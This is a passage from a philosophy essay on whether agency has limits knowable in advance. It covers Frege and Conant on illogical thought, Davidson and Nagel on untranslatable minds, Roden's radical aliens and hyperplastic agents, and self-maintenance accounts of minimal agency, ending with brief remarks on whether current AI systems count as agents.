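Perhaps agents could do without language, communities and Kant's principles, but it is harder to see how they could do without logic. In 1893, the logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. He was arguing against people who thought that the laws of logic describe how human minds work, and who would therefore have to say that one set of laws holds for us and another for these beings. Frege said that logic is about what is true, however anyone thinks, so the beings would be wrong, and he called their condition a new kind of madness.

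James Conant argued in his 1991 essay "The Search for Logically Alien Thought" that Frege's position contains a tension. If we call the beings mad, we suppose that they have thoughts that conflict with ours. But Frege also held that standing in logical relations is part of what makes something a thought.

Suppose a being makes one sound that we translate as "It is raining" and another that we translate as "It is not raining". It always produces both together and never treats either as a reason to drop the other. We would have no grounds for thinking that the second sound negates the first, and so none for thinking that the being has contradicted itself. Conant, drawing on Wittgenstein, concludes that when we try to describe an illogical thinker we fail to describe anything, so we have not understood a possibility and then ruled it out.

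Someone could object that this only shows a limit on what *we* can recognise as thought. Conant would answer that the objector still has to explain what lies beyond the limit, and that calling it "thought" doesn't explain it. Conant's argument is probably the best one for a limit on possible minds that we can know in advance, because it doesn't generalise from features of people.

It excludes very little, however. People often hold inconsistent beliefs without noticing. The philosopher Graham Priest knowingly accepts some contradictions, such as those that arise from the sentence "This sentence is false", and nobody doubts that he is thinking. He uses a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. So a thinker can reject a law that most of us accept, provided enough order remains in what it does accept. Millgram uses the phrase "logical aliens" more loosely, for specialists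 whose standards of reasoning are unintelligible to outsiders. Beings could be alien in Millgram's sense, even far more so than any human specialist, without being illogical in Frege's sense.

Conant's argument also applies only to thinkers. A bacterium that swims towards sugar neither obeys nor breaks the law of non-contradiction, because it has no thoughts to contradict each other. If it can act, logic gives us no reason to exclude it from the class of agents. And the argument does not show that a thinker must have a language or belong to a community.

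### Animals and infants

If being an agent means taking part in linguistic or cultural practices, then, as Roden remarks, almost no nonhuman animal is an agent. A dog digging up a bone would not be acting, and neither would a ten-month-old crawling towards a toy. This is hard to believe, because a baby who crawls to a toy differs from one who rolls off a bed in much the same way as a woman who walks downstairs differs from one who trips.

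Slightly older children raise a further problem for Davidson. To test whether children understand false beliefs, psychologists often tell them a story about a boy whose chocolate is moved while he is out. Most three-year-olds say that he will look for it where it is now, although he has no way of knowing that it is there. If the test measures whether a child has the concept of belief, and belief requires that concept, then a three-year-old who fails the test has no beliefs. She may ask for juice and seem to think there is some in the fridge, but she does not think so. Davidson could say that the test is too hard, and some experiments suggest that children understand false beliefs much earlier. Or he could say that children acquire the concept gradually, and beliefs along with it, in which case his boundary is vague.

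Defenders of demanding views more often reply that animals and infants have another kind of agency. Walden finds a version of this idea in Kant, who thought that instinct directs other animals, while reason lets people step back from their instincts and choose how to live. On this view, a squirrel's agency works well when its instincts lead it to forage, nest and breed as squirrels do. Korsgaard also accepts that other animals act, and thinks their instincts do for them what principles do for us.

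This is a sensible view, but it undermines the argument for bounded posthumanism. If squirrels are agents, anyone who infers from her own case that all agents answer to reasons is mistaken. The defender can avoid this mistake by replacing "agent" with "rational agent" throughout the argument. But then she has to assume that posthumans would be *rational* agents, which doesn't follow from Roden's stipulation that they are agents of some kind.

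She also cannot assume that anything without reason must act from instinct. People came to contrast instinct with reason by comparing themselves with the animals around them, and they could not have learned from that comparison whether there are other ways to act.

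## Could there be agents that no human could recognise?

Roden thinks there could be agents so unlike people and other animals that nobody could tell they were acting. He came to this idea by asking what might succeed humans.

### Leaving the human world

Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, asks whether we could describe posthumans without assuming that humans have an essence that posthumans lack. He thinks that if there is such an essence, nobody knows what it is, so he defines posthumans by their independence.

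Roden first describes what he calls the Wide Human, the system made up of human beings and the institutions, tools and domestic animals that depend on us as we depend on them. According to his disconnection thesis, something is posthuman if and only if it or its ancestors came from this system and it now acts outside the system. A factory robot belongs to the Wide Human as long as its existence depends on the job it does for humans. If a change in its abilities let it acquire its own purposes and live by them, it would be posthuman. Roden compares such beings to feral animals.

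The definition contains the word "acts", so we can apply it only if we know what acting is. Roden doesn't want to base his account of acting on humans. He defends unbounded posthumanism, which denies that every future agent must meet the conditions of human agency.

An agent can live independently of humans and still be easy to recognise. Anyone can see that a feral cat is stalking a bird. In an essay excerpted in Synthetic Zero's *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016), Roden accepts a similar point from Brassier, that something can be independent of our minds and still be intelligible to us. But he thinks that some possible posthumans would be "radical aliens", which no one could effectively interpret.

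### The paradox

Radical aliens raise a paradox, because there is something to be said for each of these claims:

1. Nobody could interpret a radical alien as acting.
2. A radical alien would be an agent.
3. Anything that nobody could interpret as acting is not an agent.

The first claim defines "radical alien". The second follows from Roden's definition, since radical aliens are a kind of posthuman and posthumans act. An interpretationist about agency would hold the third. Together they imply that a radical alien would both be and not be an agent.

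Roden presents the problem as a quarrel between Scylla and Charybdis, the sea monsters of Greek myth. Scylla rejects the third claim. She says our criteria for agency don't cover every agent, so the concept's extension includes agents we can't recognise. Charybdis finds this absurd and asks how a concept could have an extension to which it isn't applicable.

Scylla can answer that "applicable" may mean either that the concept is true of the thing or that someone could find out that it is. "Gold" is true of a nugget inside a planet that nobody will ever reach. Scylla can say the same of "agent", but she must then explain what makes the word true of the aliens. For gold, it is the number of protons in each atom, but she hasn't yet named an equivalent for agency.

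Charybdis rejects the second claim and says the aliens aren't agents, however complicated they are. Roden replies that interpretationists still haven't said who the interpreter is, so Charybdis is left with the claim that agents are whatever we call agents, given our background practices. He thinks this doesn't help when we consider a future in which humans may no longer exist.

His first point is a real difficulty for her. His second seems weaker, because an interpretationist can apply the standards of actual humans to a world without people.

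There are two other ways to resolve the conflict, which Roden doesn't stress. The three claims conflict only if there could be radical aliens, so perhaps we should conclude that radical aliens are impossible. We rule out round squares in the same way, because a round square would be both round and not round. Alternatively, "nobody" might mean "no human" in the first claim and "no possible interpreter" in the third, in which case the claims don't conflict.

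### Languages nobody could translate

The best-known argument against unrecognisable minds is in Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts that people supposedly use to organise their experience, and many philosophers and anthropologists have thought that other people's schemes might be completely unlike ours. Davidson assumed that people with different schemes would have languages that nobody could translate into each other, so he asked whether we can make sense of a language that we could not translate at all.

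Davidson considered a quick argument that we could never recognise a language we couldn't interpret. Any evidence that we couldn't interpret some activity in our language would also be evidence that the activity wasn't speech. He thought the conclusion was true, but he wanted to argue for it rather than decree that a language is whatever we can translate.

Davidson therefore looked for something else that might make an activity a language. One suggestion was that a language *organises* the world. He replied that you can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but you would be bewildered if someone told you to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. You can only organise something that contains separate things. We would have to pick out these things in ways familiar to us, and a language that organised them would be very similar to ours.

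Another suggestion was that a language *fits* the evidence. But Davidson argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. A scheme unlike ours would then be one that is largely true but that we can't translate, and he doubted that we understand this combination. Tarski had proposed a test for theories of truth. A good theory for German, written in English, has to imply a statement like this for every German sentence:

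"Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining.

The English words on the right translate the German ones on the left. If we could not translate a language, we could not write such statements for it. Davidson concluded that we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation.

Davidson then turned to languages that we can translate in part. Suppose you and a friend see a ketch, a type of two-masted sailing boat, and your friend calls it a yawl. He may have mistaken the boat, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" differently from you. Either way, as in radical interpretation, you can identify the difference only if you agree about much else. Davidson concluded that we could never be justified in saying that other people's concepts or beliefs were *radically* unlike ours.

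This argument is about speakers. Davidson could extend it to every agent that acts for reasons because he thought such agents must have a language. Someone who rejects that claim can accept the argument about speakers and still think there could be unrecognisable agents that don't speak.

It is also unclear whether the argument works even for speakers. Tarski's test requires a theory of truth to translate sentences into the language the theory is written in, but humans need not know that language. If Martians could translate a language that baffled us, they could write the theory in Martian. Davidson describes the test as using translation into a language *we* know, and his opponents dispute that addition.

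### Permanent children

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). As a realist, Nagel thinks the world may contain things we could never think about.

In his Tanner Lectures, Nagel describes how people came to realise that the physical things that cause our perceptions also affect one another and can exist without anyone perceiving them. Their true nature therefore need not resemble how they look or feel to us. He takes a similar view of minds. According to The New York Review of Books, he regards our experiences as one kind among others, some of which we may be unable to imagine.

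Nagel accused Davidson of idealism, by which he meant the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. According to Thomas, in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel also accuses physicalists of limiting reality to what we could conceive of.

According to Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, Nagel rejects the idea that if one of our general concepts, such as existence, applies to a thing, then we could also acquire the concepts needed to describe everything else about it. Nagel asks us to imagine people who always have a mental age of nine and can never understand some mathematical truths that other people can. He suggests there might be beings as far beyond us as we are beyond these people. If one of these people wondered whether there were truths that none of them could ever grasp, the answer would be yes, even though he couldn't give an example.

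Edward thinks that this makes Davidson's view seem implausible but doesn't answer Davidson's reasons for it, since Nagel never discusses the appeal to Tarski. Edward offers a different example, in which a child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign. The adults explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they go through the moves on the board. The child still can't follow, even though the explanation uses no concepts that she lacks.

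So someone can have all the words for a truth and still be unable to understand it. Edward suggests that superior beings might likewise say things that can be translated into English but that no human could understand. If so, Davidson could be right that every language is translatable even if he admitted that some things are beyond human understanding.

We might be able to describe an alien's reasons in terms of what it wants and believes, but only in a sentence ten million words long. Whether we could "interpret" such an alien would depend on whether we must understand the sentence or only have it.

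But neither Nagel nor Edward has described an agent that people could not *recognise*. The child who can't follow the checkmate still knows that the adults are playing chess. A dog can see that its owner is busy without knowing what a tax return is. If these cases are a good guide, it might be obvious to us that superior beings were doing something even if we could never grasp their reasons. Roden's aliens would have to be much stranger than such beings for us to be unable to recognise them as agents.

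### By us or by anyone?

Davidson discusses a case in which others seem to understand a language that we can't. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. This might happen if small differences added up along the way. Davidson replies by asking how we could tell that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. The Saturnian might say that he was, but we would then have to wonder whether we had understood him correctly.

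This doesn't seem enough to rule out the case. Our translations of Saturnian might have worked well for years on every other subject. Saturnians might often return from Pluto saying that the Plutonians had told them about a new comet, and astronomers might then find a comet where the Saturnians said it would be. That would be good evidence that Plutonians talk, even though we could not understand anything they said, and they might be talking even if we had no such evidence.

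Plutonians suggest a simple way out of the paradox, which is to read "nobody" as "no human" in the first claim and "no possible interpreter" in the third. All three claims are then true of Plutonians. If "nobody" means no human throughout, the third claim says that anything humans can't interpret is not an agent. There is little reason to believe this, because it would exclude Plutonians merely because humans can't interpret them. If "nobody" means no possible interpreter throughout, the third claim is much more plausible, but a radical alien must then be something that even others of its own kind could not interpret.

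This solution still requires us to say what makes a possible interpreter's interpretation correct. But it shows that there could, without contradiction, be agents that no human could interpret.

Divine Curation's blog post *Note on Anthropocentrism* (2020) accepts that our understanding of agency has to start from our own practices, but holds that we can't set a limit in advance on how far we might revise it. Future posthumans might have a concept of agency that covers both them and us, and that explains why we failed to understand them. On this view, what "we" can interpret may grow. But if our descendants call something an agent, they may have discovered something about agents or may just be using the word for something else. The post admits that it is hard to draw the line between continuing an old conversation and starting a new one.

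Roden needs an alien that is a problem on the stronger reading, too. His best attempt is the hyperplastic agent.

### The agent that can change anything

Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, calls an agent hyperplastic if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself without losing its agency or its ability to make such changes. If the taste of milk brought back unpleasant memories, a human might need hours of therapy to get rid of them, while a hyperplastic agent would find the relevant connections in its brain, or its equivalent of one, and alter them. Roden took the idea from Steve Omohundro's 2008 speculations about the goals of intelligent robots.

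Roden's argument that we could not interpret such a being depends on anomalous monism, Davidson's theory of how minds are related to the physical world. Davidson wanted to reconcile three claims: mental and physical events cause each other, some strict law applies wherever one event causes another, and there are no strict laws that could predict or explain mental events. Suppose Helen sees blood in the kitchen, and this causes her to believe that someone has murdered Justin. The second claim requires a strict law that covers this case, but the third seems to rule one out.

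Davidson's solution was that laws apply to events only under certain descriptions. In his example, a hurricane causes a catastrophe. If one newspaper reports the hurricane on page 5 and another reports the catastrophe on page 13, then the event on page 5 caused the event on page 13, but no law of nature is about page numbers. Laws might still connect the two events when we describe them in terms of winds and buildings. Similarly, Helen's new belief is also an event in her body, and a strict law can apply to it under its physical description. The theory is a kind of monism because it holds that such mental events are also physical events, and it is anomalous because there are no strict laws for events under their mental descriptions.

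Davidson denied that there could be such laws because we decide what someone believes by asking what makes the best sense of her as a whole. If Helen steps over the blood and calmly starts making lunch, we may decide that she took it for beetroot juice. We have revised our view of her belief to keep her reasonable, and physicists don't revise their descriptions for that kind of reason.

Roden assumes that Davidson is right, or that someone could repair his theory, and argues as follows:

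1. Every mental state of a hyperplastic agent is also a physical state, so the agent can change its mind by changing its body.
2. No strict laws connect physical descriptions with mental ones.
3. So the agent can't work out from the physical details of an alteration what it will believe or want afterwards.
4. Rough rules based on its earlier alterations won't help, because a rule that held for its old structure may not hold for its new one.
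5. So it can't even assume that it will keep a belief until it finds evidence against it, because its next alteration might remove the belief regardless of the evidence.
6. So it can't use talk of beliefs and desires to plan its alterations, to predict its own behaviour, or to predict the behaviour of other hyperplastic agents.
7. Humans couldn't use such talk to understand it either, and radical interpretation is impossible without it.

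Roden concludes that beings like this would stop talking about beliefs and desires, because such talk would be useless, and would have to understand themselves in an entirely different way. He doesn't conclude that beliefs and desires are unreal.

### Rough rules and saved states

The third step doesn't follow from the second. No strict law connects aspirin with the end of a headache, but people sensibly rely on aspirin. Davidson also didn't think we need strict laws to predict one another. We expect a thirsty person to drink, and we are usually right. If predicting behaviour required strict laws, humans would be as uninterpretable as Roden's aliens.

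Roden anticipates this, so his argument depends on the fourth step, which says that rough rules may work for creatures like us because our basic design stays much the same, while a hyperplastic agent can take any form. But a being that can change everything could still change one small thing at a time and see what happens. After thousands of small changes, it might have good evidence about the effects of the next one.

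Roden's own example seems to require such evidence. The agent that wants to erase its memories of milk has to know which physical change will erase them. If it can know this, some links between the physical and the mental are reliable enough to use.

He could reply that anomalous monism allows a very small physical change to have a large mental effect. But a small stroke can also have a large effect on a person, and we still predict what people do. The fourth step is far more convincing for an agent that has just rebuilt itself completely. This suggests that the difficulty of interpreting an agent depends on how fast and how thoroughly it actually changes. If a hyperplastic agent didn't modify itself for a year, we might have no trouble interpreting it during that year.

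Davidson also thought that mental facts *supervene* on physical ones, which means that there can't be a mental difference without a physical difference. Roden accepts that mental life depends on the body in some such way. Suppose the agent records its complete physical state on a day when it wants to sail round the world, then alters itself and loses the desire. If it restores the recorded state exactly, supervenience suggests that it should want to sail again. It can do this without a general law that relates desires to brains, just as you can restore yesterday's copy of a computer file without understanding the file.

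This method has limits. A person's beliefs may depend on her surroundings and her past as well as her present body. If the agent restores last month's state, in which it believed it was raining outside, it may end up with a belief about today's weather, not last month's. It might also wake up with no memory of having changed. Once it has lost the desire to sail, it may not want that desire back, so it would have to arrange the restoration in advance.

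The agent also can't learn from saved states what a completely new state will be like. But it could try an alteration for an hour, see what it now believed and wanted, and have the old state restored automatically if the result was bad. Labels such as "the state in which I wanted to sail" would then be useful to it, so Roden is wrong to say that it would have little use for such descriptions of itself.

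### Does it want anything?

Roden supposes that a hyperplastic agent would have what he calls an Agenda. It would alter itself with goals in mind rather than at random. It would want to avoid killing itself, to stay hyperplastic, and to achieve its other goals. But an observer who knew this could already interpret it. She could predict that it would refuse a change that would destroy its ability to alter itself, because it wanted to keep that ability.

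Roden answers that the Agenda has to specify states that the agent can reliably infer from physical facts, and can't be about beliefs and desires. This would change what the agent wants, but it would still want something. A person who wants a thermostat to read twenty degrees still has a desire, even though it is about a thermostat.

He could go further and say that "Agenda" is only our word for a process that guides the alterations and isn't really like a wish. But then he would need another reason for calling the being an agent. A cliff also changes shape over the years, and nobody thinks it is acting. The more the process resembles wanting, the more reason we have to accept that the being is an agent, but the easier the being also is to interpret.

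Perhaps the being does have an Agenda that no human could ever discover. Humans then couldn't recognise it as an agent, but an interpreter who could read its Agenda could recognise it. Other hyperplastic agents might be able to do this, since Roden allows that they might understand each other in a different idiom.

Davidson's essay gives a reason to doubt that the idiom would be so different. He imagines that he is Minister of Scientific Language and orders people to replace words for feelings, thoughts and intentions with words for physiological states. They obey, but for all he knows, he says, the new phrases play the same role as the old ones did. Hyperplastic agents might likewise have a technical vocabulary for what each is trying to bring about and how it represents its surroundings. If they used these words to predict and explain one another's behaviour, they would be talking about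 desires and beliefs under other names.

Roden calls hyperplasticity an ideal limit and doesn't claim that hyperplastic agents could exist in a world like ours. He uses the case to warn that our idea of agency may be parochial, and it works well enough for that purpose. But as an argument for radical aliens, it shows only that agents could change so quickly and thoroughly that humans would lose track of them.

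### Experiences we can't describe

Roden's case against human limits on agency depends partly on hyperplastic agents and partly on his argument that we know our own experience much less well than we think.

He calls an experience dark if having it gives us little or no understanding of it. An extract from his blog in Synthetic Zero's *Posthuman* (2016) gives the example of two notes that differ by less than a semitone. A listener may hear that they differ and say so, but be unable to remember the difference and recognise it later. She has had the experience but can't describe it adequately.

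In "Disconnection at the Limit", Roden suggests that our experience of time may be dark as well. Time seems to flow continuously, and philosophers such as Edmund Husserl thought we could learn what any experience of a world must be like by examining this flow. Roden objects that we can't tell whether the flow is continuous, because we would have to examine it in finer and finer detail, and our attention and memory aren't good enough. If we can't discover the structure of our own experience by having it, we can hardly use it to learn what all experience must be like.

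The same may be true of acting. Someone who raises her arm may feel that she first decides and then moves, but this feeling doesn't guarantee that her actions come about that way, let alone that all actions must.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know from her own case what every agent must be like, but it doesn't support the claim that agents differ. If our experience of acting is dark, it may hide a feature that all agents share just as easily as it may mislead us into thinking they share one. Similarly, the listener's poor memory for pitch doesn't show that the two notes lack definite frequencies, which a technician could measure.

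### Taking away the last condition

In his 2014 book *Posthuman Life*, Roden at first required only that an agent have some functional autonomy, the ability of a self-maintaining system to use its surroundings to survive. In "Disconnection at the Limit", he calls this the first form of unbounded posthumanism and then questions it. An animal maintains itself by keeping its temperature and other conditions within certain limits. A hyperplastic agent need have no such limits. It must preserve only its hyperplasticity, and Roden thinks this is too different from anything we know in biology to count as self-maintenance in the same sense.

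He therefore moves to a second form of unbounded posthumanism, in which the concept of an agent is "maximally indeterminate". He accepts that this undermines his own definition of posthumans. If we have no idea what acting is in general, we can't tell when something has begun to act outside the Wide Human, and even the line between the Wide Human and everything else becomes unclear.

Roden responds that people could learn about posthumans only by making them or by becoming posthuman themselves. Konior and Roden's *Non-Philosophy and Speculative Posthumanism* (2020) opens with his similar remark that we have no "transcendental access" to a certain space of possible beings before we make it. He means that we can't map that space in advance by reflecting on our own minds. He also thinks this leaves us unable to decide fairly whether to create posthumans, because we could evaluate the results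 only after producing them.

But people can build something without knowing what kind of thing it is. Suppose engineers build a machine that leaves the laboratory and begins rearranging stones in a desert. If they don't know what an agent is, they won't know whether they have built one or merely lost control of a machine. They would have more to observe, but they would still need some idea of which observations mattered to whether it was an agent.

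Roden's conclusion is also in tension with his argument for it. He argues that the concept of an agent must be indeterminate because hyperplastic agents would meet none of our conditions for agency. This assumes that hyperplastic agents would be *agents*. If the concept is as indeterminate as he says, there may be no fact about whether they would be, in which case they can't serve as counterexamples to anyone's conditions. Someone who thinks that all agents maintain themselves could say that a being with nothing to maintain is not an agent.

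### Unknown boundaries

Agency could still have a determinate boundary even if Roden is right that we could never find criteria that cover every possible agent. Doctors in 1800 couldn't reliably tell malaria from other fevers, yet some of their patients had the parasite and others did not. If nobody had invented the microscope, doctors might still be unable to tell the difference, but the same patients would have had malaria.

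Roden says that no theory of agency could apply to all agents. He might mean that humans could never know that such a theory was true, or that no such theory *is* true. His arguments from dark experience and from the strangeness of possible posthumans support the first claim, but only the second would show that the boundary of agency is indeterminate.

He could say that malaria is a bad comparison because the presence or absence of the parasite settled each case, while there may be nothing similar to settle whether a radical alien is an agent. This is the right reply, but it leaves him with a problem. If only human practice could settle the question, an interpretationist will say that the practice excludes the aliens, and the paradox disappears. If something else could settle it, there may be a precise boundary that we will never know about.

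Roden might do best to say that our practice determines whether the word "agent" applies to people, spiders and stones, but that nothing determines whether it applies to beings as strange as a radical alien. This indeterminacy would come from the word's meaning, so it would remain however much anyone knew. But then neither Scylla's claim that a radical alien would be an agent nor Charybdis's claim that it wouldn't be one is true.

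## Is there a minimal form of agency in living and other self-maintaining systems?

If something other than human practice determines whether a radical alien is an agent, it is presumably a feature of the alien itself. Many philosophers and biologists think they have found such a feature in the way living things maintain themselves, as bacteria did for billions of years before anyone existed to interpret them.

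### Spiders and paramecia

In his 1978 essay, Frankfurt argued that a spider acts when it moves its own legs, but not when a boy moves them with strings. He thought this was the same contrast as between a woman raising her arm and someone else lifting it. If he is right, we can't explain the contrast by abilities that spiders lack, such as weighing reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the spider directly controls its legs and that their movements have a purpose for it, namely getting from one place to another.

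Frankfurt explained agency in terms of guidance. A driver coasting downhill is guiding his car even if he never touches the wheel, as long as he would correct it if it drifted. Correction alone isn't enough, because your pupils adjust to the light without your guiding them. The creature itself must do the guiding, not merely some mechanism inside it.

Tyler Burge took up this distinction in 2009 under the name "primitive agency". He thought that a creature could act without perceiving or representing anything, as long as the behaviour belonged to the whole organism and came from what he called its central behavioural capacities. He counted a paramecium, a single cell that swims by beating tiny hairs, as an agent in this sense. But a paramecium also pumps out excess water, and it has no nervous system, so it is hard to say why its swimming is central and its pumping is only a process in one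 of its parts.

### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde make a more detailed proposal in *Defining Agency* (2009). They start with a description they hope is uncontroversial, that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They use this description to derive three conditions that they consider necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

The first condition is individuality, which means that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because we find it useful to group them. If every system needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on, much as in Brandom's regress of interpreters. A cell doesn't need an observer to draw its boundary, because it makes the membrane that holds it together.

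The second is interactional asymmetry, which means that the agent must be a source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They also considered statistical measures of influence. These work badly for someone diving off a cliff, because for most of the descent she moves almost exactly like someone who fell. Their solution was to look at who changes the terms of the interaction:

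d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. In the third, the agent's own state changes one of these conditions, *p*, over some period *T*. The diver does this when she pushes off from the rock, and gravity then pulls her down.

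The third condition, normativity, is that the agent must regulate its activity by a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet. The law of gravity isn't a norm in this sense, because a planet can't violate it. A cell, however, can fail to get enough food, and then it dies. Barandiaran and colleagues think that the cell's need to keep going gives it a norm without an observer having to supply one.

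Their own examples show how the conditions come apart.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Serves its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

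They then offer a definition meant to explain how one system could satisfy all three conditions. Slightly simplified, it says that a system is an agent in a particular interaction if and only if:

1. it is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and helps at least one other to continue, so that any of them would tend to run down outside the network;
2. it needs certain conditions that depend partly on its environment; and
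3. it changes how it interacts with that environment in a way that helps to maintain some of its own processes.

The words "in a particular interaction" matter because the same bacterium is an agent when it swims but not when a current carries it along.

### A bacterium, a flame, a thermostat and a firm

The bacterium passes all three tests. Its chemical reactions make its membrane and one another's ingredients, and it swims by rotating long filaments. When the concentration of food is rising, it changes course less often, so it tends to end up where there is more food. It doesn't need to know where it is to do this. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it can detect only whether a quantity is going up or down. A bacterium that merely drifted would still be an individual with something to lose, but it would fail the asymmetry test.

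A candle flame keeps itself going too. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, the vapour burns, and the burning makes more heat. Each process would stop without the others, and a draught can end them all. Yet Tomczyk (2024) says in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that we would definitely not consider candle flames or hurricanes agents. The flame seems to lack asymmetry, because it does nothing different when its wax runs low. It draws in fresh air, but only by being hot, so this effect belongs in the first two equations.

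This verdict depends on distinguishing the conditions of an interaction from the states of the things interacting, but a modeller can often treat the same quantity as either. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some conditions, such as whether the diver is still on the cliff, can't be rewritten as ordinary variables. That reply may work for the diver, but the rate at which a bacterium changes course looks like an ordinary variable.

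The thermostat is almost the reverse of the flame. It arguably has asymmetry, because it changes the heating when the room cools, but it doesn't make or repair any of its parts. It therefore fails on individuality, which the other conditions presuppose. Giving it the ability to repair itself would not be enough, because a householder would still have chosen its target of twenty degrees and a cold room would do it no harm. The case for calling it an agent would be much stronger if its circuits failed in the cold and it kept the room warm enough to go on working and repairing itself.

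The firm is the hardest of the four cases. It can change its prices, move to another country or go bankrupt, so it seems to have asymmetry and some norms of its own. Its individuality is harder to establish. Tomczyk describes John Mingers's objection that a self-producing system must make its own components, whereas people come from elsewhere, can leave, and can belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating communications, not people, as the components of a social system. An order leads to an invoice and the invoice to a payment, and none of them would occur without the rest. Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from the people who produce them.

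Tomczyk concludes that some groups are agents even though they are not alive, while admitting that these groups meet the conditions through their living members. That conclusion seems right for a firm that sets and revises its own aims. A subsidiary that takes every target from its parent company would be more like the thermostat, and it would fail the normativity condition.

### Where the definition gives way

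Fred Cummins, whom Tomczyk also discusses, objects to the conclusion about the kitten. He argues that if we treat the mother and kitten as one system, the warmth comes from inside it, and the family is an agent. Tomczyk accepts that observers may draw the boundary in different places for different purposes. If she is right, the account depends more on observers than it first appeared to. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) likewise asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something we ascribe to them.

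Barandiaran and colleagues' definition requires only that each process depend on at least one other process in the network, so the mother and kitten can be a single network even though the mother's heart would beat without the kitten. Every process in the mother depends on another one in the mother, and the same is true of the kitten. Unless "network" already means something stronger, the two together meet the definition, and so do the kitten and an oak tree. We could require every process to depend, directly or indirectly, on all the others. That would exclude the kitten and the oak, but it might also imply that the mother's milk production isn't part of her, since the rest of her body can do without it. This is one reason others have tried to define a system's boundary mathematically.

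The definition also has difficulty with mistakes. In 1969, the biologist Julius Adler reported that the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. This does nothing to maintain the bacterium, so if we apply the definition strictly, the bacterium isn't acting. But normativity was supposed to allow for failure. We could require only that this kind of swimming *usually* helps, but we would then need to know which other occasions count, and that may depend on the history of the species rather than the bacterium's present organisation. Tomczyk similarly says that it is hard to tell an adaptive movement that misfires from a dysfunctional one.

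Some human actions don't maintain the body. A woman on hunger strike, for example, is acting in a way that may kill her. Barandiaran and colleagues can account for such cases because they allow that networks of habits, patterns of brain activity and social practices can sustain themselves, as metabolism does. The hunger striker may be maintaining a political commitment while she starves her body. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency in this way from simple protocells to human autonomy. Including these other networks makes the theory much more plausible for people. But we can describe almost any goal as maintaining some identity, and if every such description counts, the theory no longer rules much out.

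Explaining how a creature came to have an ability is compatible with saying what the ability is. For example, we can explain by natural selection why birds fly and still say that they fly. This is a reply to some biologists who object that calling bacteria agents adds nothing, because natural selection already explains why they swim towards food.

### Does "self-maintaining" mean one thing?

Roden's functional autonomy is related to the three conditions but less strict. A system has it to the degree that it can use things around it and become useful to other systems. A fox gains some functional autonomy when it learns to open dustbins, and loses some if it breaks a leg. A robot that earned its electricity by doing odd jobs might have a good deal of it, even if it never made any of its own parts.

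He later doubted that "self-maintaining" has one sense for all possible agents, and this doubt is reasonable even for familiar ones. A bacterium maintains itself by replacing its molecules, and a mammal also keeps its temperature within narrow limits. A monastery can outlast all its original monks and buildings because new monks keep the same rule. Each "keeps itself going", but the phrase might cover three different achievements.

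Barandiaran and colleagues say that a non-living agent would need an organisation "isomorphic or analogous" to that of metabolism. Two organisations are isomorphic if their parts and relations match exactly, and there is a fact about whether they do. Analogy, however, is a matter of degree, so someone has to judge whether a given analogy is close enough. If analogy is sufficient, the boundary of agency is vague at best.

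### Other people's goals

Much of the recent dispute concerns artificial systems, which often pursue goals very well but don't maintain themselves. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, call systems that produce and maintain themselves "agential". So far, arguably only organisms qualify. The paper uses "agentic" for systems that seem autonomous but aren't fully so, such as programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks.

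Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also grant basic agency to a bacterium and deny it to current AI. Their main reason is that people specify in advance what these systems will optimise. They add that language models can't learn continuously from experience or change their behaviour by themselves. They leave open the possibility that a future artificial system might have basic agency, even if it isn't conscious.

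If the first reason is about where goals come from, it would also rule out a bacterium, which didn't choose to seek food, and a soldier carrying out an order, who is acting even though the goal came from someone else. It works better as a claim about what sustains the goals. A bacterium will die if it stops finding food, whereas a chess program that starts losing will run just as before. That difference is real, but it restates the normativity condition, and anyone who rejects that condition can accept the difference and still call the program an agent.

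The second reason depends on which systems we examine. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025, updated July 2026) describes AI agents that form sub-goals, simulate plans and evaluate them. Chai and Railton agree that people still set most of these systems' final goals.

### Comparing options

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably choose the best action, but their conditions don't mention survival.

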